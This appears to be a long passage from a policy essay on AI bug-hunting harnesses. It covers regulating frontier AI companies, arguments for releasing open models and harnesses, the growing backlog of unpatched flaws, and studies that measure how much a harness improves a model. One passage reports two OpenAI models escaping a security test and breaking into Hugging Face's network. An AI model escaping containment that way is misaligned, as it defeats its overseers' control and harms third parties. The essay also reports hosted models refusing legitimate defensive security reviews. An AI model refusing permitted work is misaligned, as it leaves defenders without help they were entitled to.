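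### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the companies at the frontier of AI development. They first object to the usual practice of choosing which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The threshold is also hard to define, because someone has to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

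Harnesses are another reason why training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, gives Claude Code as an example of a product whose harness makes the model far more capable without additional training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train. Epoch AI still considers training compute useful because companies can estimate it before training, auditors can check it later, and regulators can compare it across companies. Regulators could use it to choose which models to examine, without treating it as a measure of capability.

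Some risks do not come from any one model. A company may let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It may also own a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, which together are more dangerous than either alone. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, adds more ordinary matters, such as whether a company patches its software quickly, since an intruder could steal the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not think rules about particular uses of AI would solve this either, because users can rarely detect a danger that arose in training and such rules create paperwork for every business that adopts the technology.

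Some proponents compare AI companies with banks. Much of banking law applies to the bank itself because its products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. One sample trigger for regulating AI companies would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators in other fields already treat companies under common control as one, and the split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

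Ball and Ramakrishnan think some duty of transparency is justified, and leave open how much further the law should go. A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in its models and systems, and on how it tested for them. It might also have to adopt a plan for managing new risks, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. The strictest option they mention is to regulate companies like nuclear power stations, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

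Goemans and colleagues see regulation of companies as a useful foundation for other rules, but worry that it can turn into box-ticking. A company can appoint a risk officer, fill in every form and change nothing about what it releases. Duties to publish results are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. If Anthropic had to report what its public harness achieved with each of its available models at a stated budget, outsiders with the same access could run the harness and compare their results with the published ones.

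### Anthropic's harness and a three-person team's

Anthropic is one of the few companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to cover. Under their scheme, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. They include "integrating an existing model into a new system" among such decisions, and they want the duty to apply whatever the company calls the decision. Publishing a harness for others to connect to a model could therefore qualify.

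Anthropic could reply that its public models already found many flaws and that the harness was only a demonstration. A regulator could answer that the company and its partners had used the same kind of tools with Mythos Preview. They would disagree about the meaning of "substantial", which is no clearer than "significant". But less would depend on the answer, because Anthropic would be regulated either way and only one disclosure would be in dispute. If required to make it, Anthropic would tell the government, and perhaps the public, what the harness added. The requirement would place no duty on anyone who downloaded the harness.

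If three programmers wrote a harness that found more exploitable flaws than Anthropic's, Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme would not apply to them, because they would have spent nowhere near $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan chose a high threshold to spare start-ups the cost of compliance and to save regulators' limited time for the largest developers. The sample definition also counts spending on activity intended "to develop or train" advanced models, so even a very large company that only wrote harnesses for other people's models might fall outside it. Legislators could close that gap by counting spending on harnesses, but the three programmers would still be far below the threshold.

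Whether system governance covers the team depends on how the team releases its work. If it sells a scanning service, it is plainly the provider. It chooses the model, can check who its customers are and can refuse to scan software that a customer has no right to test. If it posts the code on GitHub, it has not built a complete system, and anyone who connects a model to the code becomes the provider of one. An honest company might then run the required tests, but an attacker would ignore them. To deal with attackers, the law would have to hold the team responsible for systems that other people build with its code, which Goemans and colleagues do not propose.

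Even the scanning service might struggle with the cost. It would have to test its system against realistic targets, repeat the tests when it changed models, and find someone qualified to judge the results. Williams and colleagues warn that such burdens fall hardest on small firms and that there may be too few experts. Large developers would gain an advantage because they already employ testers. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends protecting smaller companies because their practical knowledge could lead to better models. A public testing body could reduce the disadvantage by running the tests for small providers.

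Rules for companies give incumbents less of an advantage if only the largest have to comply, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's version. Goemans and colleagues are thinking of stricter versions, in which a company needs a licence to enter the market. Model developers could also exclude newcomers themselves. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer who must answer for every modification may forbid most of them, which would leave the three programmers with no hosted model to run their harness on.

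Harness developers could still use an open-weight model, and so could anyone who downloaded their code. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. Governments could restrict the possession and use of powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation.

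A person who runs an open-weight model on rented machines still has to deal with a cloud company. Goemans and colleagues consider whether such companies could verify their customers, scan for misuse or look for unusual patterns of computing. One of their examples is searching code for flaws, which is open to misuse and works better with more computing power. However, a large search may look like ordinary AI work, and reading what customers run raises problems of privacy law and contract. Goemans and colleagues see most promise in combining signals. For example, a warning from an automated filter and a sudden rise in computing by an unverified customer might together justify a look at selected records. An attacker who owns enough hardware would avoid these checks.

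## The view that neither can be contained and defenders should have both

A model host can't stop an attacker who has a downloaded model, a copied harness and enough hardware, and rules for large AI companies don't apply to that attacker either. Some security researchers and AI developers conclude that companies and governments should stop trying to restrict either models or harnesses. They want defenders to have capable models and good harnesses on open terms.

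Niels Provos, who wrote the open-source harness IronCurtain, thinks restrictions also serve the companies that propose them. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026), he criticises a law proposed by Anthropic that would subject some AI developers to outside evaluations and let courts pause their future releases. It would apply to developers that train large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. He argues that the law would cost Anthropic little, because it already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, but would slow cheaper rivals. In July, the Chinese company Z.ai charged $4.40 per million tokens of output from its open-weight model GLM 5.2, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

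A company can profit from a rule that also prevents harm, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether restrictions work. Provos argues separately that restrictions work only where access to models is scarce and someone can control it. He thinks the ability to find and exploit flaws has already spread too far for that, so restrictions would control lawful American users but not the capability.

The security writer Bruce Schneier puts more weight on the harness. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that smaller open models "with more sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models in performance", citing Aisle, a company that reproduced some Mythos findings. He calls user restrictions, export controls and blocked queries "all futile", since most apply in one country and don't affect models that people run themselves.

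In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), a co-founder of Coursera, describes asking Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of OpenWorker, his team's open-source agent. Both refused, so the team ran the review in OpenWorker itself with two open-weight models. Ng "cannot think of any security benefit" to such a refusal. He was also promoting OpenWorker, which he had released the week before.

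### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Competent people can rebuild a good harness from public descriptions.
2. Open-weight models are close enough to the best hosted models to do serious work in such a harness.
3. Attackers will therefore have a capable model–harness pair, whatever the leading companies restrict.
4. So restrictions mainly delay defenders.

The claims about harnesses and open-weight models are empirical. The claim about attackers is an inference from them that also assumes attackers will bother to combine a harness with a model. The conclusion that defenders should have both depends on restrictions slowing defenders more than they slow attackers, which is another empirical premise and one that supporters seldom state.

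There is decent evidence that harness designs spread. Cloudflare began with a skill of about 450 lines, run on a single repository, and has since explained publicly how it built a full system around it. Provos described IronCurtain's bug-hunting method on 29 April 2026. 0sec's *orchestration, not frontier* (2026) reports that by 7 May the developers of a rival tool, pwnkit, had listed what they needed to borrow and opened four work items. Neither case includes a test of whether the copy finds as many flaws as the original.

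People disagree more about the models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best hosted models about six months ahead of the best open-weight one and predicts that lead will last. Schneier gives it "only a few months". Provos has used open-weight models to get from discovering a flaw to a working exploit, but in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* he reports using a stronger hosted model to assess how serious one flaw was. A smaller model he tried could not run the workflow at all.

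Attackers can easily find a downloadable model without safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counts about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have deliberately trained to drop their safeguards. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Provos (2026) succeeded with a GLM model but acknowledges in *The Day After the Zero-Days* that it is too large for a laptop. Most attackers would therefore have to rent machines or pay for a hosted copy, and either way a company would have some chance of noticing them.

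To argue that restrictions harm defenders, supporters mostly cite the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the company's network. Hosted models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The company instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours.

That episode supports the argument but also raises a problem for it. If open-weight models are good enough for attackers, they are good enough for most defenders, and restrictions on hosted models do defenders little harm. If defenders really need the best hosted models, as Schneier also argues, then the restrictions put attackers who lack those models at a disadvantage. The argument could still hold if attackers get around the restrictions in ways honest defenders won't, such as using fraudulent accounts, or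 if losing a few hours matters more to a company under attack than to its attacker. Both are plausible, but a handful of refusals is too little evidence to show how often either happens.

The same premises can support a more commercial conclusion. In Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane agrees that attackers will have open models and says their targets will need "really superior models" (which OpenAI sells) to fend them off.

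### Why Hadrian and Cisco published their methods

The Dutch security company Hadrian released OpenHack on 20 May 2026. A week earlier, it had publicised a study in which its agents found hundreds of issues within hours in a dozen open-source applications used by the Dutch government. OpenHack is a set of instructions and files that runs inside an existing coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. As in Anthropic's pipeline, a second agent judges each finding, but in OpenHack a person approves every phase.

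Hadrian's *OpenHack* (2026) justifies the release mainly by arguing that attackers already have such a workflow "in one form or another", and that programmers without it would have to work it out badly under pressure. The company also describes the contents as "methodology, not weaponry", because the instructions contain no attack technique that a good security textbook lacks. That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker would want a workflow that gets reliable results from ordinary models, which is what Hadrian says is new here. Cheaper models found the study's most serious flaw for a few cents per run. Hadrian offers no evidence that attackers already have such a workflow, though it is a reasonable guess.

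Hadrian sells automated penetration testing. Its release post appears beside an offer of a product demonstration and news that the company has raised $40 million to tackle "the AI hacking crisis". Its chief executive told Help Net Security's *OpenHack* that security teams "don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities". A free tool that supports this claim is good advertising for Hadrian, which sells an alternative.

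Cisco released its Foundry Security Spec the same month (Tarre, 2026, *Cisco open-sources Foundry Security Spec for AI testing*). It is a written design that a user gives to a coding agent, which then builds the harness. Cisco did not release its own code because it is tied to the company's internal systems and would not run elsewhere. The design covers eight core agent roles and roughly 130 requirements, with a reason for each. It also sets eleven rules that builders must not break, each drawn from a failure Cisco had in production. This makes Foundry some of the best evidence that harnesses can spread without their code.

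Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* says the aim is to help "tip the scales in favor of the defenders" and leaves responsibility for implementation and oversight with the user. Cisco too has products to sell. In March, Cisco (2026) announced tools for securing companies' AI agents, and firms that build agents from its design are natural customers. It also takes part in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Cisco's *8 Years of Security Research in 8 Weeks*. The Foundry announcement argues for sharing harnesses but not for releasing the models, so it is as consistent with Anthropic's policy as with Schneier's.

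### More flaws found than fixed

Critics of open circulation can point out that the world is already finding flaws much faster than it fixes them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures below to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
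|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled. Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for every patch it learned of. The reported flaws came from a pool that had grown to 37,966 candidates by November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. More people with better harnesses would presumably add to the backlog, and some of them would not report what they found.

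The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and it can miss patches that maintainers release quietly. Many real bugs are also of little use to an attacker. On 5 November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the team behind curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The outside firms that review findings for the dashboard confirmed 94% of those they checked, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

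In other ways, the dashboard understates the problem. It counts a patch once the project releases it, even if no one installs it. Projects also fix flaws in their development code but forget to carry the fixes into the versions people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the researcher discusses searching for these missing fixes, which used to be very hard and is now easy. Attackers can search for them too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret until a patch is ready protects users less than it did.

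Supporters of open circulation reply that the flaws exist whether or not defenders look for them. Stenberg makes a similar point about curl's 45 reports, saying that somebody else with a "capable harness" would probably have found the problems if his team had not asked for the scan. Because the team did ask, it heard about them from someone who wanted them fixed.

### What a delay is worth

Anthropic's case for holding back Mythos Preview depends on what defenders do with the extra time. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. It fixed those flaws, so attackers with a similar model can no longer use them.

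Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that policing hosted models "could buy us a few months at best". Provos doubts defenders would use the time well. He cites Verizon's figures on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list, with a median time of 43 days, even though the flaws were publicized and urgent.

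The figures partly support both sides. A few months made a great difference for Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can update its users' browsers quickly. The same delay makes much less difference for a volunteer project with a growing queue, and hardly any for a factory controller that nobody can update. A delay is therefore most useful to organisations with early access and the staff to act on it. This supports a short restriction with wide access for maintainers more than a long one with access for a select group.

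Another objection is that attack is easier than defence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that defenders have to cover everything while attackers "only need one weakness to work once". On this view, giving both sides the same tools helps attackers more. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, but the model's variables can't be measured, and it illustrates the attackers' advantage more than it proves it.

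Provos replies that one flaw is rarely enough for an intruder, who usually still has to download more software, steal credentials and move to other machines after getting in. Defenders can block any of these steps without knowing which flaw the intruder used. He examined 70 publicly reported breaches and judged that three such controls could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. This is one researcher's judgment in hindsight, and it leaves about a third of the breaches unaddressed, but it weakens the claim that defenders must find every flaw.

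In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan think defenders will "eventually, probably" come out ahead on phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to update. They think cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems may face "a few years of constant hacks". Open circulation would make those years start sooner for everyone who depends on such systems, and its supporters have no good way to compensate them.

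### Patching, design and help for maintainers

Most of the measures supporters propose could be adopted alongside restrictions on models, and Anthropic recommends many of them too. Supporters and Anthropic disagree about whether these measures should replace the restrictions. Schneier, for example, wants the US government to promise not to ban models for being good at security work.

Faster patching is the most obvious measure, but AI helps with it less than one might hope. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses research he co-wrote in which about half of AI-written patches failed. Writing the patch may not be the slow part either. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A harness that filters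 out trivial findings might therefore save maintainers more time than one that writes patches.

Provos would rather make many flaws useless to attackers. His three controls are physical security keys in place of passwords, servers that cannot open outside connections without permission, and computers that run only approved programs. Google has used such keys since about 2010 and reports no successful phishing of an employee's login since then. Provos also favours processors that detect memory errors as they happen, which would protect old C and C++ code without a rewrite. Safer programming languages help with new code but prevent only some flaws. Stenberg estimates that one would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed by November. Schneier and Raghavan recommend a strict firewall for equipment that nobody can patch.

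Maintainers need people and money as much as tools. By May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) notes that many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. One way to help is to check AI findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Someone has to pay for that work, and releasing a harness for free does not fund it.

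## How harness uplift is measured

The more capability a harness adds to a model, the stronger the case for placing duties on system providers rather than controlling only the model. Supporters of model control could argue that harnesses will matter less as models improve. To test how much harnesses add and whether that changes with better models, researchers have run the same models in different harnesses, mostly on general tasks such as repairing software and answering research questions.

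### Uplift, interaction and the choice of scale

Harness uplift is the rise in a fixed model's performance when one harness replaces another. Let P(m, h) be the share of tasks that model m completes in harness h, with a fixed budget of tokens, time and attempts. If h₀ is the old harness and h₁ the new one, the uplift for model m is

U(m) = P(m, h₁) − P(m, h₀)

To find out whether the new harness helps a newer model less than an older one, subtract one uplift from the other:

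I = U(newer model) − U(older model)

Statisticians call I the interaction. If it is negative, the harness helped the newer model less than the older one. Measuring it takes four scores, because both models have to run in both harnesses.

In a hypothetical example, a new harness raises an older model's task completion rate from 20% to 50% and a newer model's from 90% to 97%. The uplift falls from 30 points to 7, so the interaction is −23 points. The newer model could not have gained more than 10 points from any change, so its smaller uplift does not necessarily mean that the harness matters less for better models.

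Log-odds avoid that ceiling. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The older model's odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. The newer model's odds rise from 9 to about 32, a gain of 1.28. On this scale the harness helped both models almost equally. By the share of failures removed, it helped the newer model more, eliminating 70% of that model's failures and only 38% of the older one's.

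The right scale depends on what the user wants to do. Someone who scans 1,000 unrelated programs cares about percentage points, because the harness adds 300 successes with the older model and 70 with the newer one. An attacker may need ten steps in a row to work. If the steps are independent and each succeeds at the rates above, the harness raises the older model's chance of completing all ten from practically zero to 0.1%, and the newer model's from 35% to 74%. The same four scores can therefore support the claim that harnesses matter less for better models when the job is finding bugs, and contradict it when the job is a complete attack.

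### Training compute as a common unit

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare harnesses with other improvements. It estimated the compute-equivalent gain of a range of techniques, including agent harnesses. This gain is the multiple of training compute that would have the same effect as the technique.

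The paper includes no new experiments and mostly derives lower bounds from other people's results. For example, GPT-3.5 in an agent harness called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem, so the comparison did not hold the compute budget fixed.

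Some of the other estimates are based on very little data. On a question-answering test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, and LATS beat a simpler harness by 39. Davidson and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds another 15 points, and calculated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to using about 400 times more compute. They call this estimate very uncertain because it extrapolates from two models. The same kind of extrapolation gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times more compute for one set of improvements on a mathematics test.

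A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for the task in question. This is a serious problem for agents. A model without tools cannot run code or browse the web however long its developer trains it, so the gain is meaningless for such tasks. Davidson and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to compare an agent with a bare model and suggested comparing two agent designs instead, though in 2023 they had little data for this.

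Later researchers have mostly followed that suggestion and reported results in points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also cites an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, who found that the typical paper's results lagged well behind the frontier on a general capability index. The audit measures how researchers choose and report their tests as well as how good their harnesses are. Neither measure converts a harness's effect into an equivalent amount of training, but researchers can still compare the effect of a new harness with that of a new model on the same test.

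### Many harnesses on the same model

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects with hidden tests that check each repair. Depending on the harness, GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6%, a difference of 20 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in a single harness added 24 points, so on this test, changing the harness could matter almost as much as moving to a model one generation newer.

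The row for the best Claude models in the collection combines two models and has a much narrower range, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The lowest score is from Opus 4, and the other two are from Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 scores differ by only 0.8 points between two harnesses, with 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands. Raising the model's reasoning setting in mini-SWE-agent made three times as much difference, increasing the score from 74.4% to 76.8%.

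Following one pair of harnesses across several models is a fairer way to look for a trend. Guo and colleagues collected figures that allow this for mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and a version of SWE-agent with extra tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Uplift in points | Uplift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
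| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

The uplift shrinks on both scales, so the choice of scale does not explain the decline. However, the comparison covers only three models from one company, and Guo and colleagues warn that their collection is not a controlled experiment, because reasoning settings and numbers of retries differ between entries.

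On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent carries out tasks through a computer's command line, OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, beat a harness called Terminus 2 by 14 points with GPT-5 but by only 9 with GPT-5.2. But harnesses still make a large difference to newer models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from 59.4% to 80.2%, depending on the harness. Among the 20 models tested with at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points.

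One explanation is that newer models learn to do what old harnesses did for earlier ones, while developers write new harnesses that get more out of the newer models. That would fit Yan's practice of cutting prompts when a better model arrives. If so, a harness published today will probably add less to future models than it adds now, but harnesses in general could remain just as important.

Harnesses can also differ in which tasks they solve. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147 problems. At least one harness solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a model's limit under one harness can be overcome with another.

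That conclusion probably overstates the harnesses' effect. Using five harnesses means five attempts at each problem, and a single harness run five times would also solve more than it does in one run. Hao and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how many of the extra 37 problems needed a different design. This may not matter to an attacker who can test whether an attack works, for example by using a crash detector to find memory errors. That attacker can run all five harnesses and keep whatever succeeds.

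### A comparison planned in advance

Starace published hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. The study used GAIA, which tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

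On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, the largest difference that harnesses made to any model. Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less for more capable models, and rejected that prediction after seeing the results. Opus also gained more than Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, on a log-odds scale. Over both levels of difficulty, the change of harness added 1.20 to Opus's log-odds and 0.67 to Haiku's.

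The 28-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and an editor, so the figure combines the effects of harness structure and tools. A technical fault also ended many of the Claude runs in the two structured harnesses. The figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures cuts the difference to 14 points. At least some of the faults occurred after the software had trimmed a long history, so excluding the affected runs may remove some of the hardest ones from the structured harnesses' scores.

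Starace acknowledges that only the two structured harnesses, which had the same tools, give a clean comparison. With the faulty runs excluded, their scores on the harder questions suggest a different conclusion.

| Model | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 71.0% | 3.5 |
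| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.7% | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 |

Among the Claude models, the choice of harness made a large difference for the weakest and almost none for the strongest, as Starace had originally predicted. Gemini does not fit this pattern. Although it is a strong model, it did 11 points better in the harness that suited Haiku worst, so which harness is better depends on the model.

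The ranking of the models also depended on the harness. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct, Opus came first with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini came first when it planned and then executed. Findings from other studies differ on how common such reversals are. Starace cites Ndzomga's analysis of 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks, in which scores changed but the order stayed stable. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a study of 66 model–harness combinations in which the order reversed. If reversals are common in security work too, a government that tested every model in one harness could restrict the wrong model.

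### Harnesses written by stronger models

A strong model can also write a harness for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a builder model 195 questions with their answers and let it write and revise a harness for a target model with fixed weights, usually GPT-5.4-mini. They then scored the finished harness on 3,900 questions about what people in short stories believe, want or intend to do.

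Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of questions correctly. Over 57 runs with various builders, the average rose to 76.3%, an uplift of 27.5 points, and every run improved on the starting score. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a harness, so a small model with a good harness could beat a larger one without it. A harness that human researchers had designed for this kind of question scored slightly higher than the best run, at 93.9%.

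Part of the gain did not require a stronger model. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 points in one coding environment and 22 in another when it wrote its own harness. Harnesses from other builders produced average gains of 31 and 27 points in the same environments. Those averages include some weak builders, and GPT-5.5's harnesses beat the self-built ones by about 19 points. More reasoning by the builder also helped. Harnesses by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest.

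With the same five builders, the weaker target, GPT-5.4-mini, gained 26 points, while the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%, gained 11. Gemini's gain was 42% of GPT-5.4-mini's in points but about 66% in log-odds, so some of the apparent decline comes from the choice of scale. Qian and colleagues propose a "headroom law", under which uplift grows with the share of questions the target gets wrong. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, since a model cannot gain more points than it is missing. Every builder also made Gemini worse on at least one of the four question sets.

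Many of the successful harnesses barely used the target model. In the best run, ordinary code and rules answered 86% of the questions, and one harness built by Opus 4.7 used only code and rules and scored 87.9%. The builder had worked out rules for solving the puzzles and written them as a program. In such cases the uplift measures the builder's skill much more than any hidden ability in the target.

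An approved user of a restricted model like Mythos 5 could ask it to write a bug-hunting harness for a public model and then pass the code to anyone. The developer could close the user's account but could not recall the code. Anyone who had the code could use whatever skill the restricted model had put into the harness's rules, tests and instructions, without access to that model. Anthropic would face a similar problem if it used a restricted model to improve a harness and then published the harness.

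How much skill can move into code this way depends on the task. Code could answer about 94% of the questions in the most regular of the four question sets, but 36% in the set that relied most on free-form dialogue. Accuracy also fell from almost 100% to 70% on questions about nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and so on) as the nesting got deeper. These experiments did not involve security, but sorting duplicate crashes seems closer to the regular questions, and inventing a new chain of exploits closer to the hard ones. The builder also needed examples with known answers, which a bug-hunter could get from old flaws and a crash detector.

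Judging by the self-built harnesses, restricting the model that writes a harness would achieve less than it first appears, because public models can write useful harnesses too. The effect of a restriction depends on how much better the restricted model's harness is than the best one a public model would write. A developer could measure this difference before publishing anything by having both models write harnesses for the same open-weight model and testing them on unfamiliar software.

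Hao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on software repair, data science, mathematics and everyday digital tasks. Harnesses that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for GPT-5-mini averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best of three human-designed methods. When GPT-5-mini wrote its own harnesses, they failed to beat the human designs in most domains. This is compatible with the 17- and 22-point gains above, which Qian and colleagues measured against no harness. The two experiments suggest that a modest model can write a harness that is much better than none, but that a strong model may be needed to improve on published human designs.

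### Budgets, baselines and leaked answers

Unequal token use is the most common reason to distrust a large uplift. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in the Terminus 2 harness, with a median of 79,000 input tokens per attempt, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, with a median of 755,000. Guo and colleagues list token counts for four harnesses with this model, and the harnesses that used more tokens scored higher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from processing more tokens rather than from a better design. Researchers can check this by giving the harness that uses fewer tokens extra attempts until it has used as many as the other, then plotting each harness's score against its token use.

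Higher scores do not always come from using more resources. In the GAIA study, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls on each of the harder questions, while the plan-then-execute harness made about six and generally scored higher. Harnesses with the same time limit can also use different amounts of time. Wang and Huang set limits of at least ninety minutes, but in 53 of 54 runs with a very small model, the rival harnesses stopped within two minutes.

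Those runs also show how a weak baseline can inflate measured uplift. Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird, a harness for small open-weight models on a Windows computer, and compared it with three harnesses designed for large cloud models and mostly for other operating systems. With the very small model, Mingbird scored 0.82 out of 1 and the best of the other three scored 0.27. The gap is relevant to someone choosing among these four programs on that computer, but it is weaker evidence of how much a good harness adds, because the other three were not built for those conditions.

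Switching off parts of a single harness can identify what caused a difference in score, which a comparison of whole programs cannot do. When Wang and Huang disabled five of the six checks that stop Mingbird from declaring a task finished too early, its score on 18 tasks that had played no part in the design fell by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). The result covers only this one group of features.

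Measured uplift also depends on whether the baseline includes a harness at all. On WebArena, a test of using websites, GPT-4o scored 13.1% alone and 54.6% in its best harness, an increase of more than 41 points. Against the weakest named harness, the increase was 35 points. If a policy is meant to measure what a new harness adds to the tools people already have, it should use the best existing harness as h₀, which will usually give a much smaller figure than either of these.

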